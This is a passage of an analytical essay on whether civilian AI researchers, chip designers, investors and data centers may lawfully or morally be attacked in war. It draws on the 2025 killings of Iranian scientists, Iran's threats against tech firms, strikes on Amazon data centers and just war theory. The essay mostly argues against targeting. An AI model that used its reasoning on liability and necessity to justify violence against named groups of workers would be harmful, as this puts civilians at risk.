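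For scientists, direct causation is the hardest condition to meet. The Red Cross wrote that "scientific research and design" do not cause harm in one step, and it treated making and transporting weapons the same way. Such work increases an army's capacity to fight, but other people must still decide to use what it produces. Work that forms an integral part of a specific military operation is an exception. Even workers in a munitions factory remain civilians, so an attacker may not shoot them on their way to work.

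The experts with military backgrounds objected most strongly to the treatment of homemade bombs. The Red Cross considered assembling a roadside bomb too remote from the explosion, unlike planting or detonating it. At the time, such bombs were causing more coalition casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon, and the people building them often worked near where the bombs would go off. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who attended the meetings, recalls in Articles of War that he and others thought this closeness in time and place should count.

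The Red Cross also recorded, in footnote 121, that the experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected from direct attack. But some doubted that this could hold in extreme situations where one civilian's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value for the outcome of an armed conflict", as with nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

### The dispute over June 2025

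Schmitt accepts the three conditions but rejects the requirement of a single causal step. Since 2004 he has argued that lawyers should ask how critical an act is to the use of force against the enemy. If an army could not attack without someone's work, he would treat that person as taking part even if the work was several steps removed from the attack.

He then applies the conditions to scientists who are building a nuclear weapon. He thinks the threshold of harm is easy to meet, because an army can limit what its enemy dares to do just by having such a weapon. His example is Ukraine's hesitation to strike deep into Russia. The scientists meet the belligerent nexus condition if the purpose of their work is to produce a weapon, even if their government forced them to do it. But a physicist whose general research happens to help the program does not meet this condition, even if the weapon would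 not work without that research.

In doubtful cases, Schmitt would lean toward finding that a civilian is taking part in hostilities. He argues that soldiers will lose respect for a law that protects people who are helping to kill them, and that a broad rule gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. To judge the killings, he would need to know how advanced the program was, what each scientist contributed and whether Iran could deliver a weapon. On the public evidence in June 2025 he leaned toward thinking the attacks lawful, but he said he did not have enough facts to decide.

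Mekhennet and colleagues found that neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had begun to build a bomb, which weakens the factual case for that view. Schmitt's comparison with roadside bombs also supports Israel's case less than it first seems to. A bomb-maker in Baghdad was dangerous because someone might plant his bomb that night, whereas Iran, by American estimates, was still months away from a nuclear weapon.

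Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who also attended the Red Cross meetings, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In a 1990 study, he distinguished civilians who support the general war effort from those who work directly on the military effort, such as the scientists who developed radar and rockets during the Second World War, whom he considered civilians "in name and garb only". In a 1989 Army memorandum, he had suggested a rule of thumb that a civilian may be a lawful target if the government excuses him from military service because he is more useful to the war in his job. That rule could cover many people. South Korea, for example, lets some science and engineering graduates work in laboratories instead of serving as soldiers, and few of them have anything to do with weapons.

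Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs the International Bar Association's Rule of Law Forum, told Mekay that the scientists were lawful targets if Iran was actively pursuing a nuclear weapon and their work was essential to producing it. Otherwise, she said, killing them was unlawful. Like Schmitt, she would judge each scientist's case separately.

Dumont and Budelmann reject this approach. They regard the scientists as civilians and conclude that killing them deliberately was a war crime. The deaths could have been lawful only as proportionate incidental harm in attacks on military objectives, and that defense would be difficult to make for strikes on homes. They distinguish Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who they say worked as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but they found no confirmation that the same was true of the scientists killed in June 2025.

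They also describe an "overwhelming consensus" among experts that scientists do not take a direct part in hostilities. That claim is stronger than the record supports. Schmitt remembers a fair amount of sympathy in the meetings for treating some weapons differently, although not everyone agreed. According to footnote 121, the experts mostly favored protection but some had doubts about extreme cases, which fits his account.

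Nils Melzer, the lawyer who drafted the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, has warned that a test based on how critical a person is would be easy to abuse. The attacker would use secret intelligence to decide who was indispensable, and would have reason to exaggerate people's importance. Schmitt's hope that a broad rule would keep civilians away from the fighting is less convincing for scientists. A truck driver can see that he is approaching the front, but a scientist may not know that an enemy considers her indispensable until it attacks. The same test would also expose the attacker's own weapons scientists to attack, including physicists at Los Alamos if the United States were the attacker.

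Footnote 121 gives Israel only limited support. It records doubts but doesn't create an exception, and it concerns expertise that might decide the outcome of an armed conflict. In 1943 the war was already four years old, and an atomic bomb could have changed its result. The war of June 2025 began with the attack that killed the scientists and ended after 12 days, too soon for them to have produced a weapon. Some defenders of the attack argue that Israel and Iran were already in a long armed conflict. If so, the footnote would fit better.

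Israel also had to justify killing the scientists when they were not at work. In the Red Cross's view, a civilian who takes part in hostilities regains her protection when she stops, even if she intends to start again. Critics call this a revolving door, because a bomb-maker could regain protection every evening. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* rejects such protection for people who take part repeatedly, and Schmitt agrees. A lawyer who defends the strikes on the scientists' homes must therefore show both that weapons research is direct participation and that the scientists did not regain their protection when they went home.

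Neither Israel nor Iran has joined Additional Protocol I, so only the customary version of the rule binds them, as it would bind the United States in a war with China. The American government accepts as custom that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection, but it denies that the Protocol's wording of this rule fully reflects custom. This leaves it more room to decide who is taking part and for how long. Dumont and Budelmann note that an American document describes civilian scientists in key weapons posts as "quasi-combatants". They consider this a minority view, but it matters because the United States holds it and would probably be a party to any war over AI.

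### Iran's threat to technology companies

On 31 March 2026, a month into the second war, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets". The list included Intel, Tesla, Microsoft, Google and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and businesses. The Guards accused the companies of helping to plan assassinations, told employees to evacuate, and warned people living within a kilometer to seek safety. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, examines the threat in *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026).

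The declaration did not change anyone's legal status. A government cannot make all of a company's staff lawful targets by listing the company, because direct participation in hostilities depends on what each person does. An accountant at Tesla keeps her protection whatever the company sells to the military, even if she ignores a warning to leave.

Palantir is the hardest company on the list to classify. Its Maven system analyzes military data to find possible targets, and news organizations have reported that American forces used Palantir's AI for this purpose in Iran. Palantir says people choose and approve the targets. But it also sends civilian engineers to work closely with customers and set up the software for their operations.

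Keskin Kalyon concludes that most Palantir employees are protected. Data scientists, human resources staff and engineers who work on general AI infrastructure keep their protection because they build a capacity that others may use later. Employees lose protection only while they operate Maven or Gotham, another Palantir system, to supply intelligence for a particular military operation. An employee who maintains Palantir's software for a hospital has no belligerent nexus, regardless of what the company's chief executive says about supporting the military.

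Keskin Kalyon goes somewhat further than the Red Cross on one point. She would treat an engineer who runs an intelligence system for the ongoing campaign against Iran as taking part in hostilities, even if the engineer does not know which strikes will result from the intelligence it produces. She relies on Melzer's example, in which someone who trains fighters for a planned attack can be taking part without knowing when or where it will happen. But a campaign can last for months and cover a whole country. If helping a campaign is enough, an attacker could claim that anyone who updates the software during those months is taking part, which comes close to the broad test she wants to avoid.

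Companies are already preparing for such claims. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, warns that an aggressive enemy may target employees who refine AI models used to identify military targets. It advises companies to teach staff which work carries this risk and to tell potential enemies that their employees are not taking part in hostilities. That may help an enemy acting in good faith, but an attacker outside an office often cannot tell an engineer who runs a targeting system from a colleague who maintains a payroll program. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat the person as a civilian.

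### Five people who work on AI

Under the three conditions, a person's protection depends on what they are doing, so two employees with the same job title can have different protection. Suppose two states are at war and one of them uses AI from both a commercial company and its own military laboratories.

A military officer who works on AI is the simplest case, because the three conditions do not apply to her. The enemy may target her as a member of the armed forces, even if her job is checking software for errors and she has never taken part in an operation. A civilian doing the same work keeps her protection. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers. Under the Red Cross guidance, reservists are civilians when not on active duty.

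A civilian engineer who runs a targeting system during a current campaign may also be a lawful target. Her work meets the threshold of harm because the Red Cross counts passing on tactical targeting information as military harm. It meets the test of direct causation because identifying targets is an integral part of the attacks that follow. Her contribution is still direct if an officer has to approve each strike, just as the shopkeeper's radio message is still direct when a gunner decides to fire. Her work also has a belligerent nexus because it helps one army attack another. In the Red Cross's view, she regains her protection when she stops this work and goes home. The American view would allow the enemy to target her at home too if she does the work regularly.

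A technician at a commercial data center replaces broken drives and keeps the cooling system running. Some of the machines may hold military data, so her work could help the army enough to meet the threshold of harm. It does not meet the requirement of direct causation, because she only maintains a capacity that other people use. It also lacks a belligerent nexus, since she provides the same service to the army, a bank and a hospital. An attacker may not lawfully target her, although she might still be killed incidentally in an attack on the building if it is a military objective. Her position would change if the army assigned her to keep a targeting system running during a particular raid, which would be more like loading bombs onto an aircraft before a mission.

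A safety researcher tests whether a model deceives its users, or tries to make sure that people can shut it down. She usually meets none of the three conditions, because she is trying to prevent harm and is not helping either army. But if she makes a targeting model more reliable for use in the current campaign, she may be taking part just as the engineer is. Schmitt's question about how critical a person is could also wrongly single her out if a company refused to release a model without her approval. That would make her indispensable to the company without giving her any part in an attack. His requirement of belligerent nexus would still protect her.

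The most important case for proposals to stop foreign AI projects is a researcher training a general model. Her model may reach the battlefield. According to Keskin Kalyon, Palantir's chief executive has confirmed that the company's systems used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the Iran war. The army's use of such a model could meet the threshold of harm. But the Red Cross excludes research and design from direct causation, and her work contributes to an attack only if a contractor builds the model into a military system, soldiers operate it and a commander orders the strike.

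Her work also lacks belligerent nexus, so even Schmitt's broader approach would protect her. He would not treat a physicist as a target merely because her research turned out to help a weapons program. The same reasoning applies to someone who trains a model to write software and answer students' questions, even if the army later buys it. She differs from a scientist designing a neutron initiator for a bomb, who can hardly be working toward anything except a weapon.

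Her position would be weaker if she joined a secret government project to build a superintelligence that could disable the enemy's nuclear forces and win the war. The project would have a belligerent nexus because it would be designed to help one side defeat the other, and it would meet the threshold of harm if it was likely to succeed. The dispute would then be about direct causation, as it was in June 2025. Schmitt and Parks would probably regard the project's most important scientists as lawful targets. The Red Cross guidance would still protect them unless their research was part of a specific operation, though footnote 121 shows that some of the experts would have had doubts.

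### Research that might cause an accident

Many people who want to stop frontier AI fear a fatal loss of control more than an enemy victory. If such an accident were likely, the research would easily meet the threshold of harm. It would still lack belligerent nexus, because nobody would have designed it to harm one party to the war for the benefit of another.

The same is true of other dangerous work in wartime. If a lethal virus escapes from a badly run laboratory and kills soldiers and civilians on both sides, the virologist who was studying it may deserve prison, and her government should have closed the laboratory. But she was not fighting for either side, so the enemy could not lawfully have shot her the week before the escape as a participant in the war.

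If the virologist knew about the risk and accepted it, she would be reckless, but her work would still lack belligerent nexus, which requires that an act be designed to harm the enemy. The same is true of an AI developer who ignores evidence that his model is dangerous. The number of people who might die does not change this, because the size of the harm matters to the threshold of harm and not to the nexus.

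A government that wants to target researchers has a better legal argument if it fears that a rival will use superintelligence to defeat it. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that fear when they defend sabotage as self-defense, though they do not propose killing anyone. Yudkowsky's main fear is that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill people on every side. That fear gives every government a reason to want the work stopped, but no legal ground for treating the researchers as combatants.

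## Whether dangerous research forfeits moral immunity

Some moral philosophers hold that a person can lose her right not to be harmed even while the law still protects her. In their view, whether she loses it depends on what she is responsible for, regardless of whether she is taking part in hostilities. If they are right, a government that killed a leading AI researcher might break the law without wronging her.

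The case against AI researchers extends an older argument about weapons factories. It has four premises:

1. Civilians are immune from attack because they threaten no one.
2. Munitions workers help to threaten the enemy, so they partly lose their immunity.
3. Weapons scientists resemble munitions workers.
4. AI researchers resemble weapons scientists.

If all four resemblances hold, AI researchers partly lose their immunity too. But the argument can fail even if each resemblance is fairly close, because the small differences between the munitions worker and the programmer add up.

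### Why civilians are immune

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), gave civilian immunity its best-known modern defense. He argues that all people have rights to life and liberty, which they keep unless they do something to lose them. A soldier loses them by fighting. Even a frightened conscript has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Civilians have not done this, so nobody may use their deaths for a military purpose. A newspaper owner who campaigned for an unjust war may be guiltier than any private fighting in it, but he keeps his immunity because he is not dangerous in Walzer's sense.

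Jeff McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that people do not lose their right not to be attacked merely by posing a threat. He borrows Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. The guard threatens the robber's life but keeps his right not to be shot, because the robber had no right to be robbing the bank. McMahan thinks a soldier who defends his country against aggression keeps his rights against the aggressors for the same reason. Walzer replies that robbers choose to rob, while states compel soldiers to fight. McMahan answers that compulsion may excuse a soldier from blame but does not make the killing permissible.

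Surprise attacks raise a further difficulty. McMahan imagines an army still in its barracks, equipped only for defense and with no plans for war. Its soldiers threaten nobody, so by Walzer's test they should be as immune as civilians. A preventive strike on an AI project could also come before anyone on the other side had mobilized.

A person can also be responsible for a threat without posing it. Seth Lazar's *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017) gives the example of an American president who orders a drone strike but does not fire the weapon. Harmlessness may therefore be a poor explanation of why civilians are immune, even though most are harmless. An AI researcher at work is harmless in Walzer's sense, but McMahan would ask what her work is likely to cause.

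### Guns and food

Walzer makes an exception for munitions workers. He distinguishes people who make what soldiers need to fight from people who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. When military necessity requires it, an enemy may attack workers in a tank factory, but not workers in a food-processing plant. The tank workers are not armed and ready to fight, so Walzer treats them only partly as soldiers. An enemy may attack them in the factory, while they are doing the work that threatens him, but not in their homes.

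That limit rules out the attacks on Iranian scientists in their homes and cars, even if weapons scientists count as munitions workers.

In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Cécile Fabre (2009) challenges the distinction between civilians who supply an army with weapons and those who supply it with food. Civilian workers also provide transport, shelter, protective clothing and medical care, and soldiers could not fight without these supplies. If a munitions worker loses her immunity because she contributes to the fighting, it is hard to see why the person who packs the soldiers' rations should keep hers.

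Walzer could answer that soldiers need food because they are human, and would still need it if the war ended, whereas only an army needs tank shells. This argument works well for food but less well for body armor, which keeps a soldier alive so that he can go on fighting.

According to Saba Bazargan's *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering* (2017), Fabre thinks that civilians who contribute to a war are immune from deliberate attack, but only because most wars have both just and unjust aims and civilians typically cannot know which of them their work promotes. Her challenge may therefore extend immunity to people who make shells rather than remove it from people who supply bread. But it would protect fewer people in a project with a single, plainly unjust aim.

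### From the factory to the laboratory

Tamar Meisels applies this debate to nuclear scientists in *Assassination* (2014), written after the first killings in Iran. She accepts that scientists are legally civilians and that the moral arguments against assassination are powerful. But she notes that just war theories do not give weapons factories and their employees absolute protection. Some partly extend combatant status to civilians who pose a threat or are responsible for an unjust one. She concludes that scientists who help to make weapons may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm.

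The comparison with munitions workers is strongest for a scientist designing a part that is useful only in a bomb. She may contribute far more than any one factory worker, but her work usually takes longer to reach a battlefield. A shell might kill someone within days of leaving the factory, while a bomb design may need years of other people's work before it threatens anybody.

It is also harder to say when a scientist is at work than when a tank worker is, because she takes her knowledge home and might seem never to be off duty. But a tank designer takes her expertise home too. If knowledge were enough to remove Walzer's limit, scientists would lose their immunity at all hours and be as open to attack as soldiers.

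The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron opposes narrowing civilian immunity. He starts from the ban on murder, to which the permission to kill enemy combatants is an exception. Anyone who wants to kill scientists is asking to widen that exception and needs a better reason than that scientists resemble soldiers in some respects. Waldron accepts that the line between soldiers and civilians may be partly conventional. But he argues that the convention saves lives only if armies treat it as fixed, and that they will stop doing so if each government may reopen it whenever a group of civilians seems dangerous enough. He also asks governments to consider how their enemies would use any new principle for killing.

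A separate objection is that killing a named noncombatant without due process is extrajudicial execution and murder, as Michael Gross (2006) argues in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*. He has suggested judicial review, or trials in the suspect's absence, but acknowledges Meisels's point that neither is easy to apply consistently. An article in *Small Wars Journal* asks why someone who accepts the killing of scientists should spare the truck drivers who supply their laboratories.

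Waldron's argument shows why governments should keep the rule, but it does not prove that every scientist has kept her moral rights. McMahan also separates these questions, writing in *Targeted Killing* (2012) that laws cannot simply restate moral permissions, partly because states that abuse a legal permission can do unusual harm. A person could therefore agree with Meisels about a particular scientist and still want the law to protect him. But a government that kills him sets a precedent, so it has to consider Waldron's objection even if it is right that he has lost his moral rights.

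### Responsibility for an unjust threat

McMahan offers a way to reach Meisels's conclusion without comparing scientists to factory workers. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar 2010) sets out the version in McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009). On this version, a person becomes liable to defensive harm when she is morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat to someone else. She must be able to choose rationally and control her actions, and she must have made a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to the threat. She need not pose the threat herself or deserve any blame for it.

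Lazar illustrates this with a man who loses his job, legally buys a gun and attacks his former boss. The gunsmith did not know what the man was planning, but she bears some responsibility because she chose to sell him the gun and knew that people sometimes misuse guns. Lazar points out the uncomfortable consequence that McMahan's theory would let the boss use the gunsmith as a shield, even if she died, if he could save himself only that way.

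How much harm a person is liable to suffer depends on how responsible she is. McMahan imagines an owner trying to stop a thief from taking a vase. The owner could break a bottle over his head, which would certainly stop him, or kick him in the shins, which might not. If the thief is culpable, she may use the bottle. If he is responsible but blameless, she should try the kick, and in some cases she should accept a few bruises to spare him a worse injury. By the same reasoning, a government facing a blameless researcher may have to try a less certain way of stopping her project, and accept some harm itself, before it considers killing her.

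Unlike desert of punishment, which might hold even if the punishment helps nobody, liability to defensive harm requires that harming the person do some good, usually by preventing a wrong. Once a project has ended, its former staff are therefore no longer liable to attack for having worked on it.

Liability also differs from a lesser-evil justification for killing an innocent person. Under that justification, the victim keeps her rights, but they are overridden because others would otherwise suffer much greater harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "supreme emergencies" as rare cases where killing noncombatants is needed to avert an unconscionable threat. Arguments from supreme emergency are lesser-evil arguments, so they do not show that a researcher has forfeited any rights.

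McMahan thinks people can be liable before they attack. A terrorist planning a bombing has already made it more likely that innocent people will die, and if this is the last chance to stop him, his intended victims should not have to bear the risk. McMahan compares him to an enemy soldier asleep in camp, who will fight when he wakes. He sets three conditions for killing such a terrorist. The terrorist must be responsible for making the murder of innocent people more likely by intending, planning or preparing an attack. Killing him must be the best way to avert the threat, given its chance of success and the danger other methods pose to innocent people. The lives it is expected to save must substantially outweigh the expected harm to bystanders.

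An AI researcher would rarely meet the first condition, because she is not planning to murder anyone. Extending McMahan's account to her requires arguing that she is responsible in the same way as the gunsmith, who took a foreseeable risk without meaning any harm.

### A bar too low or too high

Lazar argues that McMahan cannot both protect civilians and allow soldiers to fight. If slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable to lethal force, soldiers with a just cause may kill almost any enemy soldier, but also a great many civilians. Taxpayers fund the war, and a math teacher may give a future gunner the skills he needs. Lazar cites an estimate that as much as a quarter of the population in modern industrialized countries works in war-related industries.

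If liability requires more responsibility, most of these civilians are not liable to attack, but neither are many soldiers. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the people aboard do not attack anyone directly. Some other soldiers never fire their weapons, and some believe what their government tells them about the war. An enemy pilot cannot know which soldiers are responsible enough to be liable, so he would have to stop fighting even if his cause were just.

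McMahan replies that nearly all soldiers on the unjust side are at least partly culpable, so their opponents may presume that any given soldier is culpable. In his view, most civilians bear too little responsibility to be legitimate targets, and killing them almost never averts the threat. Taxpayers fund many worthy things besides the war. Lazar thinks McMahan is too harsh on soldiers, who often have poor information and good reasons to trust their leaders.

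Bazargan describes other responses. Bradley Strawser would replace the two categories of combatant and noncombatant with several degrees of each, based on how liable a person reasonably appears to be. Bazargan argues that nearly all soldiers, including ineffective ones, are liable through complicity in what their army does. Janina Dill and Henry Shue think most soldiers contribute too little for killing them to be necessary and proportionate. On their view, a war can be justified only as the lesser evil, and the deaths of enemy soldiers count as much, or nearly as much, as those of civilians.

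David Rodin argues that defensive force should normally be directed at the person whose action is closest to the harm, which would protect most civilians. *The Dissipation of Liability*, Kelly's article in a West Point journal, recounts Rodin's example of a cutler whose knife a stranger uses to threaten someone. Few people would think the victim may kill the cutler, even to save his own life. Rodin makes exceptions for chains of command and criminal conspiracies.

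Helen Frowe objects that the last person to act may not be the most responsible. She imagines a minister whose fraud leads to the release of a dangerous prisoner, who then attacks someone. The minister knew that his fraud would endanger the public, and it seems odd to protect him just because the prisoner carried out the attack. Kelly defends a version of Rodin's view in which soldiers volunteer to bear the liability for their whole society. Frowe convincingly replies that people who pose an unjust threat should not get to decide among themselves whom their victims may attack.

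The same dilemma arises on a smaller scale in an AI company. If the bar for liability is low, recruiters and payroll staff are liable along with the researchers. If it is high, perhaps only a few leaders are, and an attacker outside the company would struggle to identify them. Bazargan's appeal to complicity supports the attacker's case less here than in war, because soldiers, unlike AI staff, join an organization whose purpose includes killing. On Rodin's view, the target of force would be whoever decides to run a dangerous system, rather than the engineers who trained it.

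### From the model trainer to the paying user

Most AI work differs from weapons work in its purpose. A bomb that kills thousands has done what its designers intended, while an AI system that did so would usually have failed badly from its developers' point of view. Soldiers may use a general-purpose model, but so do accountants and schoolchildren. In a 2006 article that First Things quotes, Walzer wrote that bridges carrying army supplies were easy to justify as targets, but that power and water were "very much like food" because everyone needs them. On that reasoning, a general-purpose model is closer to electricity than to a tank, though a model built to guide missiles is not.

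Walzer also distrusts attacks on distant dangers. He would let a state strike first only if its enemy plainly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A race to superintelligence might meet the last of these conditions, and a government building a system to disarm its rivals might meet all three. A company that wants to sell software does not plainly intend to injure anyone, however dangerous its product. Walzer was writing about when a state may attack another state's army, and he objected even to killing soldiers who only might become a threat.

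Many developers sincerely believe they are making the world safer. On McMahan's account, a sincere developer can be blameless but still responsible, so she might still be liable, though to less harm. Lazar gives ignorance more weight as an excuse, because soldiers have to judge a war on secret or disputed facts, and nobody can know in advance how it will turn out. Developers face similar uncertainty about superintelligence, but they have heard the warnings and can usually resign. Tomaselli, a critic of Walzer, argues that workers in war industries may be more culpable than soldiers because they are not under military command. A well-paid engineer who could find another job has less excuse than the Iraqi conscripts who faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf wars. However, even a reckless developer is liable to lethal force only if nothing less would avert the threat.

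Of all the people connected with an AI project, a model trainer comes closest to a weapons scientist. She helps to create the system that might do the harm, and she knows about the danger. She also resembles the careful driver in one of McMahan's best-known examples, whose well-maintained car swerves toward a pedestrian through bad luck. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if he has no other way to save himself, because the driver chose to take a dangerous machine onto the road. But it would be wrong to shoot careful drivers as they leave home. The trainer's liability depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much of that likelihood is due to her, and whether the risk is unjustified. If her company's work prevents a more reckless rival from building something worse, she has lost none of her rights.

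A safety researcher may work beside people doing dangerous research, but she is trying to make the catastrophe less likely. Lazar says the US Army's lawyers, whose job is partly to restrain other soldiers, fit awkwardly into a theory that makes every soldier on the unjust side liable. The safety researcher's position is similar. She might contribute to the danger if her tests give the company false confidence, or if her improvements let it release a model it would otherwise have held back. Still, an attacker would need strong evidence that her work does more harm than good before claiming that her death would reduce the risk.

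The *chip designer* is more like the cutler or the gunsmith. People can use his chips to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather, and any harm would depend on many other people's decisions. Rodin would protect him for that reason. McMahan might assign him a little responsibility if he knows what his largest customers intend, and more if he designs a chip for one secret project. But killing him would not affect the chips already installed in data centers.

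An *investor* may be more responsible than a junior engineer. Unlike a taxpayer, she chose this project, could have put her money elsewhere and hopes to profit from it. Bazargan argues that some war profiteers are liable to lethal force even if they contributed nothing to the war. But the argument covers people who trade in large quantities of goods stolen from civilians by force and who culpably refuse to make restitution, and an AI investor has not done that. Her death would also achieve very little once the company had spent her money, since her shares would pass to her heirs. If investing made a person liable, a nurse whose pension fund holds the same stock might be liable too.

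A *paying user* contributes least. His subscription helps to fund the next model, as a taxpayer's money helps to fund a war, but cancelling it would make almost no difference to the company. Igor Primoratz, however, argues that civilians in a democracy can be liable for supporting an unjust war, even if they contribute little or nothing to it. Robert Sparrow, in *Hands up who wants to die*, objects that whether someone is a legitimate target then depends on his state of mind. Two people could buy the same subscription, and only the one who hoped for superintelligence would be liable. A theory that exposes either of them to attack requires far too little for liability.

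### What one death would achieve

Even a researcher who bears some responsibility is not liable to lethal force unless killing her is necessary. In an invented example, an AI project has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and its 1,000 staff contribute equally to that risk, so each person's share is 0.005 percentage points. If the project can replace 95% of what each person contributes, killing one of them reduces the risk by 5% of 0.005, or 0.00025 percentage points, from 5% to 4.99975%.

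The killing has a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Killing all 1,000 people would still leave a 4.75% risk, because the project would replace most of their work.

The small reduction in risk does not by itself make the killing disproportionate. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.00025 percentage points saves 20,000 lives on average. Someone who judges actions only by expected deaths might accept the killing, even though the researcher's death would prevent nothing in 399,999 cases out of 400,000.

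The example is a bigger problem for the claim that the killing is necessary. Any measure that cuts the overall risk by one part in 20,000 does as much good as the killing. Hiring the researcher away would remove her from the project without killing her, and better security or a modest improvement in testing could easily reduce the risk more. If the killing also made the project more secretive and raised the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it would do four times as much harm as good. After the killing of Iran's leading weapons scientist in 2020, Iran gave inspectors less access.

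Necessity depends on the difference a death would make. The arithmetic measures that difference, but not moral responsibility. McMahan and Fabre both connect liability to the size of a person's causal contribution, but Carolina Sartorio argues in Justice Everywhere (2020) that causation does not come in degrees. If she is right, nobody can calculate a researcher's share of responsibility by dividing the risk by the number of staff.

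A defender of targeting might object that the same calculation would also rule out killing soldiers, since one private's death hardly changes the outcome of a war. But an army that loses enough soldiers has to stop fighting, whereas the project in the example would still pose most of its risk even after losing everyone. To change that, the attacker would have to kill people faster than the project could replace them.

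His better answer is that a real project depends on some people more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten leading researchers account for half of the 5% risk and are only 20% replaceable. Removing one of them would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, 800 times the reduction in the first example. He would say that the first example spreads the risk across payroll clerks and junior programmers whom no sensible government would target.

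This answer makes killing look more useful, but the attacker still has to know who the ten are. The Manhattan Project's scientists misjudged even Heisenberg's importance. The ten may also be the people best able to shut down a dangerous system. If a project depends on ten people, a government could stop most of its work by persuading them to leave, which is much easier than persuading a thousand. The case for killing them is strongest if their own government keeps them in a secret weapons program and will not let them leave. They would then be in much the same position as the nuclear scientists Meisels wrote about.

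## When a data center becomes a military objective

A government that will not kill a rival's researchers may still want to destroy their machines. The law is simpler for buildings than for people because it doesn't depend on whether the target is taking part in the fighting. An attacker may destroy a data center if it is a military objective, but otherwise it is a civilian object and attacking it is prohibited, whatever the attacker would gain. People call a site that serves both an army and ten thousand shops "dual-use", but the term has no legal effect.

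### The definition word by word

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Lawyers accept this definition as customary law, so it also binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

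Michael Schmitt, the law professor who examined the killing of Iran's scientists, explains the definition of a military objective in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, 2026). He wrote it after Ukrainian drones killed eight employees at two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Ukraine's president said the warehouses supplied parts for military drones.

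An attacker has to assess each object separately, and may not declare a whole company or industry to be a military objective and then attack its sites on that basis. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that Ukraine was targeting Wildberries as a whole, because the same campaign covered the company's payment systems and contact centers, which have nothing to do with drone parts.

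An object is military by *nature* if it is made for war, like a tank, and it remains a target even when idle. Schmitt thinks civilian infrastructure can never qualify this way. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein disagreed about oil. He thought modern armies depended on it so heavily that even crude oil fields and pipelines were military by nature, as Casey Biggerstaff, an Army officer who teaches law at West Point, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). Someone could one day make the same argument about AI chips. But most lawyers reject it for oil, and applying it to chips would make every large data center a target throughout any war, whoever was using it.

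*Location* matters for a bridge on the enemy's supply route and could matter for a data center inside an army base. Most disputes about commercial data centers concern *use* (what the building does now) and *purpose* (what the enemy intends to do with it later).

The *effective contribution* must be real, but it can be indirect. A power plant that supplies an enemy command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. The US Defense Department's manual says the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association calls for a proximate link to the fighting.

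A *definite military advantage* is concrete and perceptible. Schmitt does not count damage to the enemy's economy or morale, or pressure on its government to make peace. The advantage must exist at the time of the attack, so an object can stop being a military objective. A warehouse that stops handling drone parts becomes a civilian object again, unless the attacker has good reason to expect it to start again.

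An attacker who doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. The Defense Department accepted this presumption in its manual only in 2023, after previously denying that the law contained one. The attacker does not have to be completely certain, however. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that how much doubt is tolerable depends partly on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause.

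Data centers make the presumption hard to apply. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that cloud companies spread work over many buildings and move it according to demand, and that outsiders cannot see what any one site is processing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know. An attacker's intelligence about a site could therefore be out of date by the time of the strike.

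### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI, a London defense institute, gives that date in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Intercept puts the strikes three days after the war began, and Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* gives 3 March as the day the news came out. The dates probably differ because Amazon did not confirm the damage until late on 2 March, as reported in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

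A third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon said that a drone had landed nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts all three sites as targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, so the drone may have missed. Iran's intended target matters legally because an attack aimed at the data center was lawful only if the building was a military objective, while damage from an attack on something else would be incidental harm.

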